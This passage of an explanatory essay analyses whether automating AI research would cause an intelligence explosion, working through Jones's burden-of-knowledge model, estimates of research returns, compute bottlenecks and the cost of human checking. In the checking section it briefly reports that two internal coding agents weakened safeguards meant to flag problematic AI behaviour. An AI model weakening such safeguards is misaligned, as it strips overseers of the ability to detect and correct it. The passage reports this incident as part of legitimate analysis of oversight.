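The model treats better software only as a way to run more AI researchers. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls this something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making themselves smarter. The model also has no separate term for breadth of expertise, so any effect of the burden of knowledge must be part of *h*.

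### The two parts of *h*

Jones's growth formula shows where. It has the same form as the standard model, with λ equal to 1 − σ and

h = (1 − χ) + β(δ − 1/ε)

The first part is larger if easy ideas are running out, and the second part is the burden of knowledge.

An AI researcher that mastered its whole field and kept up as the field grew would have constant breadth, so the second part of *h* would disappear. The table uses the same values as the earlier worked example (χ = 0.3, β = 0.5, δ = 2 and ε = 1).

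| Researchers | λ | h | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| People whose expertise narrows (σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.67 |
| AI with constant breadth (σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.14 |
| AI with constant breadth and more duplication (σ = 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.71 |

With these numbers, the feedback loop accelerates instead of fading if automated researchers escape the burden. But it still fades if copies of one model duplicate one another's work much more than people do.

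This illustration uses Jones's formula, but neither Jones nor any forecaster offers it as an estimate. It assumes that AI researchers face no growing burden of knowledge, that easy ideas run out as fast for them as for people, and that a formula for the productivity of a whole economy also works for software.

The last assumption is wrong for at least one of the values. When δ is 2, a field becomes four times as deep each time its technology doubles. Eth and Davidson cite an Epoch AI estimate that the efficiency of training language models doubled about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, or about 16 times. At that rate, the field would have become four billion times as deep in 11 years, and nobody could have entered it. The illustration therefore shows how escaping the burden could matter, but the size of the effect has to be estimated another way.

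### Being broad and staying broad

Automated AI researchers may start out with much broader knowledge than people, which would raise their productivity once but not affect *r*. Their breadth may also not shrink afterwards, which would lower *h* permanently and affect *r*.

The first effect can still be large. Suppose a human specialist has mastered 1% of her field and an AI system has mastered all of it. The AI knows 100 times as much, so with β at 0.5 its output is 10 times as high (the square root of 100). The next table applies such a jump to the same illustration. Without any gain from breadth, the first doubling of efficiency after full automation takes 12 months.

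| Advantage of the AI researchers | First doubling | Each later doubling takes | Time for eight doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 32% longer than the last | 308 months |
| They start out broader, but then narrow as people do | 1.2 months | 32% longer than the last | 31 months |
| They start out as narrow as people, but don't narrow further | 12 months | 7% less time than the last | 76 months |
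| Both | 1.2 months | 7% less time than the last | 8 months |

The AI researchers in the second row have an *r* of 0.67, compared with 1.14 for those in the third row, but they make software 256 times as efficient in less than half the time. The third group catches up only after about 12 doublings, when software is some 4,000 times as efficient as at the start. The first few years probably matter most to anyone preparing for a takeoff, and over that period the jump could easily matter more than whether *r* is above 1.

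A tenfold jump is probably an overestimate, though. If β is 0.1, mastering the whole field instead of 1% of it raises output by only 58%. People also work in teams, whose members fill some of the gaps in each other's knowledge, so an AI system should have a smaller advantage over a whole laboratory than over one specialist.

The number of AI researchers could produce a much bigger jump. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many AI researchers one company could run. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and AI systems use roughly 500,000 tokens on research tasks of up to a day's work. That is enough for 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the estimate is off by a factor of ten in either direction. The calculation assumes that AI systems as good as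 human experts would cost about as much to run as today's systems.

If a company replaced 2,000 human researchers with 20 million equally good AI researchers, and λ were 0.8, software would improve about 1,600 times as fast. With *r* at 0.67, the pace would then decline, but it wouldn't return to its old level until software was 100 million times as efficient. This is the strongest argument for the suggestion in *From AGI to ASI* that rising research difficulty may be only a minor friction, since enough researchers could keep progress fast for a very long time despite the eventual slowdown. By the same reasoning, the burden of knowledge would also be a minor friction, and escaping it would make little difference.

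Forecasters don't usually believe in a speed-up that large. Eth and Davidson guess that full automation would cut software's doubling time from about six months to a month or two, making progress three to six times as fast. So they must expect something other than the number of researchers to limit progress, and Trammell's ceiling on how much research a laboratory can use at once would do that. If such a limit applies, it could shrink a tenfold gain from breadth just as it shrinks a ten-thousandfold gain in the number of researchers.

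*From AGI to ASI* is also more cautious overall than the phrase "minor friction" suggests. It calls the size of the frictions an open research question and notes that growth in finite systems typically levels off, forming an S-shaped curve.

### What the data say about *r*

Researchers can estimate *r* before anyone automates AI research. If software efficiency and research effort have both been growing steadily, *r* is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. As Trammell describes the reasoning, if software has improved faster than research effort has grown, the extra effort seems to have more than made up for the increasing difficulty, so a loop in which software supplies the effort should accelerate.

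Several groups have done this calculation for different parts of computer science. The table combines the earlier figures collected in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) with that paper's own estimate. The ranges aren't strictly comparable because some are 90% intervals and others are 95% intervals.

| Estimate by | Type of software | Central value of r | Range |
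|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues (2024) | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Davidson and Houlden (2025) | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill (2025) | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill (2025) | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but only one of the ranges is entirely above it.

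Eth and Davidson drew on similar data. They cite an *r* of 1.6 for how efficiently AI systems learn from trial and error and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard kind of logic puzzle. They also roughly estimate an *r* of 4 for algorithms in general, because the typical algorithm for large problems has become about 28% more efficient each year while the number of programmers and computer science graduates in the US has grown by about 7%. They warn that this last estimate is especially uncertain.

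Their best guess for *r* in AI software was between 1 and 4. This range is based partly on judgement rather than measurement, since they thought that improvements made after the main training run might double *r* and that new capabilities might double it again. They then lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2, because all the historical progress came while researchers' computing power for experiments was growing, and it would not grow in a takeoff on fixed chips.

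Tadepalli's estimate is the most recent, and it comes closer to measuring what matters for a takeoff. The number of AI researchers a developer can run depends on the cost of running a model, while most earlier estimates measured the cost of training one. Tadepalli combined an estimate of how fast the running cost has fallen with three estimates based on training, and arrived at an improvement of about 2.5-fold a year. Staff at the leading laboratories has grown about 2.4-fold a year since ChatGPT's release in late 2022. In the continuous rates that economists use, the ratio of improvement to staff growth is 0.92 divided by 0.86, or 1.07.

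If he had used only the estimate based on running costs, *r* would have been 1.36. He gave that estimate less than full weight because it came from a small set of models over a short period.

Tadepalli then varied all his inputs over their plausible ranges. Software efficiency improved fast enough for a takeoff in 56% of his simulations. In 49%, AI's share of research tasks also grew fast enough. He stresses that 49% is not the probability of a takeoff, because it depends on ranges chosen to span the published evidence. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* offers a guess of roughly 50% for the chance that the software loop alone would sustain acceleration.

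### How good are these estimates?

Ho and Whitfill themselves think the data are poor, and they titled the article containing their estimates *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Chan and colleagues, who rely on these estimates, explain several of the problems with the data.

Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers in a field, but a field's boundaries are hard to define. Language models use ideas from computer vision, so a count of language researchers misses some of the people responsible for progress. A wider count would include many people whose work had nothing to do with language models. These errors affect *r* only if the number of people wrongly left out or included has grown at a different rate from the rest, which may well have happened in a field that has changed so quickly.

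Growing computing power is a more serious problem. Some inventions, such as the Transformer, help much more at large scale, so some of the apparent progress in software may come from having more chips. This would make the estimates too high. But most of the estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run, which would make them too low.

The estimates also suggest that the data can't separate the two exponents behind *r*. λ averages 1.40 and *h* averages 1.01 across the three fields that Ho and Whitfill studied. Taken literally, a λ above 1 means each researcher becomes more productive as the field gets more crowded, so σ in Jones's model would be −0.4. That is possible if researchers learn a lot from one another, but Tadepalli's model rules it out by assumption. When software and research effort both grow steadily, many pairs of exponents with the same ratio fit about equally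 well.

The choice between these pairs changes the forecast speed of a takeoff. Chan and colleagues used Ho and Whitfill's averages to calculate that, if nothing else slowed it, AI progress would become ten times as fast about 17 months after full automation. In their calculation, efficiency first doubles in 4.5 months, which is today's pace, and each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. If λ were 0.8 and *r* were unchanged, each doubling would take 86% as long as the one before, and progress would take about 28 months to become ten times as fast.

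Experiments could help with some of this. For example, a company could give research teams randomly chosen amounts of computing power and compare how much each team improves the same software. This would show how far progress depends on computing power rather than on researchers, which is hard to tell from historical data because the two grew together.

### Does anyone subtract the burden?

All of these estimates compare the number of researchers with progress, so they can't separate the burden of knowledge from fishing out any better than other aggregate data can.

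The forecasters attribute the growing difficulty of research to fishing out. Eth and Davidson write that people pick the lower-hanging fruit first, and Chan and colleagues use the same image. Tadepalli gives two examples of easy gains that AI researchers have already used up: removing duplicated text from training data and finding the right balance between model size and the amount of data. Neither has much to do with how long people take to learn. Eth and Davidson come closest to the burden of knowledge when they mention that the average quality of researchers may have changed as their number grew, but they don't correct for it.

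Mi and colleagues do include a burden of knowledge in their growth model, but it applies only to human researchers.

Harrison was therefore right that forecasts based on human researchers leave something out. The omission makes *r* too low for AI researchers, by an amount that depends on how much the burden has slowed AI research so far.

### A short period in a young field

In Jones's model, the burden's part of *h* is β times the rate at which breadth shrinks, divided by the rate at which technology improves. We can calculate this part for AI without knowing how deep the field is.

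Suppose AI researchers have been losing half of their breadth every decade. This is far more than the 6% a decade in Jones's patent data, and Nee and colleagues found no narrowing in computer science. Losing half every decade is a continuous rate of 0.069 a year, compared with 0.92 for software efficiency. With β at 0.5, the burden contributes 0.5 × 0.069/0.92, or about 0.04, to *h*. If λ is 0.8, Tadepalli's estimate implies that *h* is 0.75. Subtracting the burden's contribution leaves 0.71, which raises *r* from 1.07 to 1.13.

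That correction is small. If the uncertainty around Tadepalli's estimate kept the same shape, the share of his simulations in which efficiency improves fast enough would rise from 56% to about 61%. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, subtracting 0.04 from *h* would make the tenfold acceleration arrive a little over a month earlier. If narrowing were only 6% a decade, *r* would change too little to show in the second decimal place.

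The burden matters little here because laboratories have more than doubled their staff every year and software has improved at a similar rate. The slow decline in what each person knows is small by comparison. *r* would rise from 1.07 to 1.5 only if researchers had lost about a third of their breadth every year, so that after three years they knew less than a third as much of their field as before.

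Expertise in AI could narrow that fast, given how much researchers publish, and reviewers at AI conferences have become less confident in their judgements. But people also kept moving into AI in large numbers, and deep learning let newcomers skip much of what earlier researchers had to know. If researchers' breadth has been stable or growing, the estimates contain no burden to subtract.

Other differences between people and AI could easily matter more than the burden. An increase in duplication from σ = 0.20 to σ = 0.24 would cancel the whole gain in *r* from 1.07 to 1.13. Laboratories that more than double their workforce every year may also have to hire weaker researchers, as Ekerdt and Wu argue happened in American research more generally. If average ability at the laboratories had fallen by 10% a year, correcting for that would raise *r* to about 1.22, a bigger change than the one from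 the burden. Published estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by a factor of about ten, and Tadepalli finds that this rate accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether a takeoff occurs, more than all his other inputs combined.

### Where the burden could weigh more

The same narrowing has a much larger effect in a slow-moving field. The next table compares the leading AI laboratories with a hypothetical field with the same *r* of 1.07 but a workforce that grows by only 4% a year. Both columns use β = 0.5 and λ = 0.8, and show what *r* would be for researchers whose breadth stayed constant.

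| Speed at which human expertise has narrowed | Leading AI laboratories | Field whose workforce grows 4% a year |
|---|---|---|
| No narrowing | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| By 6% a decade | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| By half every 30 years | 1.09 | 1.67 |

Most of science and industry is closer to the right-hand column, so the burden may have contributed a lot to the slowdown in the wider economy while barely affecting AI.

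Escaping the burden could matter for forecasts that include more than software. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if these two feedback loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation of other sectors produced a singularity, meaning infinite growth in the model, within six years.

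If the burden of knowledge contributes to those diminishing returns, AI researchers that escaped it would weaken the effect most in the slower sectors. Chip design is an obvious candidate, because it is an older field and the number of researchers in it has grown far more slowly than at AI laboratories. But Eth and Davidson cite an estimate of about 7 for the returns to research in computing hardware. That estimate may be somewhat too high, and it is based on spending rather than the number of researchers. If it is even roughly right, hardware research is already well above the threshold, and a lighter burden would make progress faster without changing whether it accelerates.

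Progress in AI software could also slow, perhaps eventually from 150% a year to 10%, because laboratories can't keep doubling their staff every year. If human researchers were still losing half their breadth every decade by then, the burden's part of *h* would be about 0.35 instead of 0.04. Estimates of *r* based on human researchers would then fall, but some of that fall would not apply to AI researchers.

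Escaping the burden is therefore a weak reason to raise today's estimates of *r*. It is a somewhat better reason to doubt forecasts in which *r* drops quickly as AI research matures, though how much better depends on why the forecaster expects the drop. Eth and Davidson expect *r* to decline because software will approach physical limits, which don't depend on how much researchers know.

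## What else would hold research back?

Besides learning what is already known, researchers choose questions, write code, run experiments and check the results. Even if learning took no time or effort, this other work would still limit how much faster research could go.

In his 2025 paper on AI in research, Jones presents a model that can quantify this limit. He divides research into many tasks, which people or machines can perform. The effect of AI then depends on the share of tasks it performs, how good it is at them, and a parameter θ (theta) for the strength of bottlenecks.

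### If learning were free

θ determines how the output of different tasks combines into overall progress. Suppose a project has two equally important tasks, each with an output of 1, and output on one of them rises to 100. If θ is 1, progress is the ordinary average, 50.5. If θ is −1, progress is the harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower value. It rises only to 1.98, and it could never exceed 2 however well the first task went.

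Jones assumes that a laboratory has a fixed budget and spends it as effectively as it can. Suppose θ is −1 and the laboratory spends a fifth of its budget on learning what is already known. If learning became free, it could spend 25% more on everything else. Learning would also no longer lower the harmonic mean, which would raise progress by another 25%. Together these would make research about 56% faster (1.25 × 1.25). If learning had taken a tenth of the budget, research would be 23% faster. If it had taken half, research would be four times as fast.

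Jones's 2025 model has no separate task for learning, so these figures are only an illustration. They also leave out any improvement in ideas from broader knowledge, which his older model represents with β. But a laboratory that saved a fifth of its budget would still fall far short of the tenfold accelerations that some forecasters discuss.

### How high is the ceiling?

In several of Jones's examples, machines account for a third of research spending, which is roughly the non-labour share in American and OECD statistics. If machines became infinitely good at the tasks they already do, the laboratory could spend 1.5 times as much on its human tasks, and the harmonic mean would rise by another factor of 1.5. Progress would then be 2.25 times as fast. Even that overstates AI's potential effect, because the non-labour third includes buildings, materials and instruments such as microscopes.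 If AI could perform only half of those tasks, progress would be at most 1.44 times as fast.

AI can raise the ceiling much further by taking over tasks from people. If people keep a fraction ρ (rho) of the tasks they do now, and machines are infinitely good at everything else, progress speeds up by a factor of

1 / (⅔ρ)²

The ⅔ is the share of spending that goes to people at the start. Jones calculates the first, second and fourth rows of this table, and the same formula gives the others.

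| Share of human tasks that AI takes over | Largest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
| 90% | 225 times |
| 99% | 22,500 times |

Halving the remaining human work quadruples the ceiling. Going from 90% to 99% automation therefore raises it a hundredfold, while automating the first 25% less than doubles it.

Real machines would fall short of these ceilings. Jones finds that AI would need to take over roughly half of the human tasks to make progress ten times as fast, however good it was at them. If it took over 60%, machines would have to become about 100 times as productive on average, compared with about ten times if it took over 80%. Many brilliant AI systems would therefore be less useful than systems that can do nearly every part of the job.

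These figures describe the initial jump in the rate of progress. The rate after that depends on how fast the remaining ideas get harder to find, as in the calculations of *r*.

### Why bottlenecks might be this strong

Jones takes θ = −1 from a study he published with Mohammad Ahmadpoor in 2019. They estimated θ separately for hundreds of scientific and technical fields, based on how a team's research results varied with its members. It was below zero in every field and about −1 in the median one. If one researcher's usual output is 10 and her equally important partner's is 2, a θ of −1 predicts about 3.3 for the pair, below the ordinary average of 6.

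That study compared people, so its estimate may overstate the bottlenecks that an AI system that knew every field would face. Human teams may have strong bottlenecks partly because of the burden of knowledge. If a team's only chemist is weak, the others can't do the chemistry for her. The AI system could put more effort into whichever task was going badly.

Jones also has evidence that doesn't depend on teams. His computer can invert a large matrix in a minute, while doing it by hand would take him a lifetime, but economics has not sped up nearly as much. The economist Bronwyn Hall makes a similar point about particle physics in her discussion of his paper. Computers transformed some of the field's key tasks, yet people still do a large share of the important ones, partly because new tools can create new work for them.

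These examples are good evidence that θ is negative, but they don't establish its value, and the ceilings are sensitive to it. At θ = −½, the ceiling becomes 3.4 with no further automation, 8 with 25% and 3,375 with 90%.

The effect of AI should also differ between fields. Jones expects the largest gains where the work is nearly all thinking, as in pure mathematics and software design. In drug development or particle physics, experiments are a large share of the tasks, so even a superintelligent system might speed up progress only modestly. The recent wave of AI proofs fits the prediction about mathematics. AI research is partly software design, but researchers also need to test their ideas on expensive chips, so it falls somewhere between these two kinds of field.

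### Which research tasks can agents already do?

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) has some of the best figures on how much of this work AI can do alone. In October, agents completed an estimated 46% of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. Some of the improvement could therefore come from people learning what agents are good at.

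Success rates still ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models. If a project depended equally on both, the ordinary average would be 52%, but the harmonic mean would be 38%. Jones recommends the harmonic mean for judging AI on projects where one mistake can ruin the result.

When an AI fails a task, a person can usually step in and keep the project going, but the project then moves only as fast as the people available to help. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that, over an earlier six-month period, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

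Researchers still complained about the agents' judgement and "AI slop", according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). When asked about some of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, they credited people, but they said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas. The tasks left to people may be changing quickly, so any estimate of the automated share could soon be out of date.

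### Can more thinking replace experiments?

Even if agents did every task that people do now, they would still need computing power for experiments. A better researcher might need less of it, either by designing each experiment carefully or, having read the whole literature, by knowing that someone has already tried an idea. But promising ideas eventually have to be tested, and a million researchers can't run a million times as many tests on the same chips.

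Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily thinking and computing power can replace each other. They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, when computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' salaries. Laboratories should have shifted heavily towards computing if the two are good substitutes, but changed their mix of the two little if research needs them in fixed proportions.

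The elasticity of substitution is the percentage by which a laboratory raises its ratio of computing to staff when computing becomes 1% cheaper relative to staff. If it is above 1, extra thinking can make up for a shortage of computing, but if it is below 1, the shortage eventually stops extra thinking from helping.

Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of 2.58 when they measured computing directly, but −0.10 when they assumed that useful experiments have to be close in size to a laboratory's largest models. Those models grew so fast that, under this assumption, each experiment became more expensive relative to salaries even though chips became cheaper. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Jones's θ of −1 corresponds to an elasticity of 0.5.

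The next table applies these values to a laboratory that increases its thinking a thousandfold but keeps the same chips. It assumes experiments accounted for half of research spending at the start.

| Source of the elasticity | Elasticity | Increase in effective research effort |
|---|---|---|
| Whitfill and Wu, measuring computing directly | 2.58 | About 330 times |
| Jones's median field | 0.5 | Just under 2 times |
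| Whitfill and Wu, counting near-frontier experiments | About 0 | None |

In the last two cases, even a laboratory that had completely escaped the burden of knowledge would benefit little, because its researchers would have better ideas but be unable to test them.

We can't tell from the data which case is right. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 yearly observations, and they assumed, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024, that every laboratory always used a third as much computing for research as for training. As they acknowledge, this amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, so the second estimate could be badly wrong. The first estimate rests on better data, but taking the size of training runs into account completely changed the answer, which should not have happened if the first estimate described research correctly.

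The disagreement is largely about whether small experiments predict what will work in large models. If researchers can learn from experiments a thousandth of the size, the same chips can run a thousand times as many. This large gain happens only once, so to keep escaping the limit, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at drawing conclusions from small tests. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already make some predictions from very small experiments. They think more research could plausibly improve these predictions, but call the overall evidence mixed.

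More efficient software may not solve the problem either. It lets a laboratory do more with each experiment, but it also lets the laboratory train a more advanced model, and the experiments have to keep up with that model. In a software-driven takeoff, running the AI researchers would also use chips that their experiments need. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) therefore treats computing for the AI researchers and computing for their experiments as separate inputs, either of which could become a bottleneck. Tadepalli's model leaves out experiments, so his finding that software improved fast enough for a takeoff in 56% of simulations doesn't account for this limit.

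Newer evidence, from 2026, is less direct. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

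This counts against the view that a shortage of computing was already stopping progress from speeding up. It is much weaker evidence about a takeoff with a fixed supply of chips. Computing for training is not the same as computing for experiments. Outsiders also can't examine METR's reasoning about bottlenecks because Anthropic redacted that analysis, as Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR reports in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

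A twofold speed-up is also compatible with strong bottlenecks, which could still easily prevent a tenfold one. The Rundown AI reports that by August, Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work. If we treat that as taking over 26% of human tasks, Jones's formula gives a maximum speed-up of about fourfold. The comparison is loose because Claude worked under human supervision and an AI company spends far more than a third of its budget on machines.

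In OpenAI's survey, the median respondent would give up 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff to keep their agents, according to EconoTimes. This hints that researchers consider losing a given percentage of their computing power slightly worse than losing the same percentage of their colleagues.

Data could also limit research. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress beyond 2028. AI developers can partly avoid this limit by having models practise on problems whose answers a program can check. AI research suits that approach, but each trial also uses computing power.

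### The burden of checking

People could remain a bottleneck even if AI did all the research. Suppose a company refuses to use a result until someone on its staff understands it. A researcher who used to need 40 hours to produce a result now needs four hours to understand one that agents have produced. She can handle ten times as many results as before, however fast the agents work. If the results become more complicated and each takes eight hours to understand, she can handle only five times as many.

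If people had to check the agents' work, the human burden of knowledge would return. To understand a new result, a checker also has to understand the earlier results it builds on, and agents may have produced many of those in the past month. In Jones's original model, expertise narrows in proportion to the rate of technical progress, so if AI made progress ten times as fast, the people checking it would lose breadth ten times as fast. The model also assumes that each new generation trains to reach the frontier as it stands at the time. During a rapid takeoff nobody would have time to train a new generation, so the existing experts would probably fall behind.

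Checking already takes work in mathematics. The day after its October release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error undermined one argument and the work that depended on it, and it revised 14 others. The Rundown AI suggests that a surge in AI research could similarly require laboratories to spend more time on replication and review.

But people don't always have to understand a result to rely on it. OpenAI also released formal versions of many of its proofs, which a computer can check line by line. In AI research, a company can train a model with a proposed change and see whether it learns faster, even if nobody knows why the change works. Jones notes that AI systems that can check their own work could be critical because they would reduce the need for costly human verification.

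A test only finds the problems it measures, though. In October, according to EconoTimes, OpenAI reported that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. A test of training speed would presumably have missed that. Chan and colleagues warn that people who take less part in AI research may lose the expertise they need to find and fix such problems. Human checking would then get harder as it became more important. Chan and colleagues also warn that nobody yet knows how to use AI systems reliably for this kind of oversight.

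AI could also move the delays to later stages of research. If agents make hypotheses easy to produce, researchers may accumulate more than they have time to test or check. That backlog wouldn't necessarily mean lost progress, because many of the extra hypotheses may not be worth testing.

If hypotheses piled up, the burden of knowledge would explain only part of the backlog. People need time to understand a hypothesis, but they also need time and equipment to test it, and faster learning wouldn't remove the delay from testing. Testing a drug can take months or years, but many tests in AI research are much quicker, so understanding could account for more of the delay there.

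The delay that checking adds to AI research will therefore depend heavily on what companies require before they use a result. In an example from Anthropic, Claude worked out why a pipeline had failed, fixed it and tested the fix, but left an engineer to decide whether the company should use it. An engineer who trusts the tests could approve it in a minute. If the company wants her to understand the repair first, she may need a day, or longer if she has to learn how the rest of the pipeline works.
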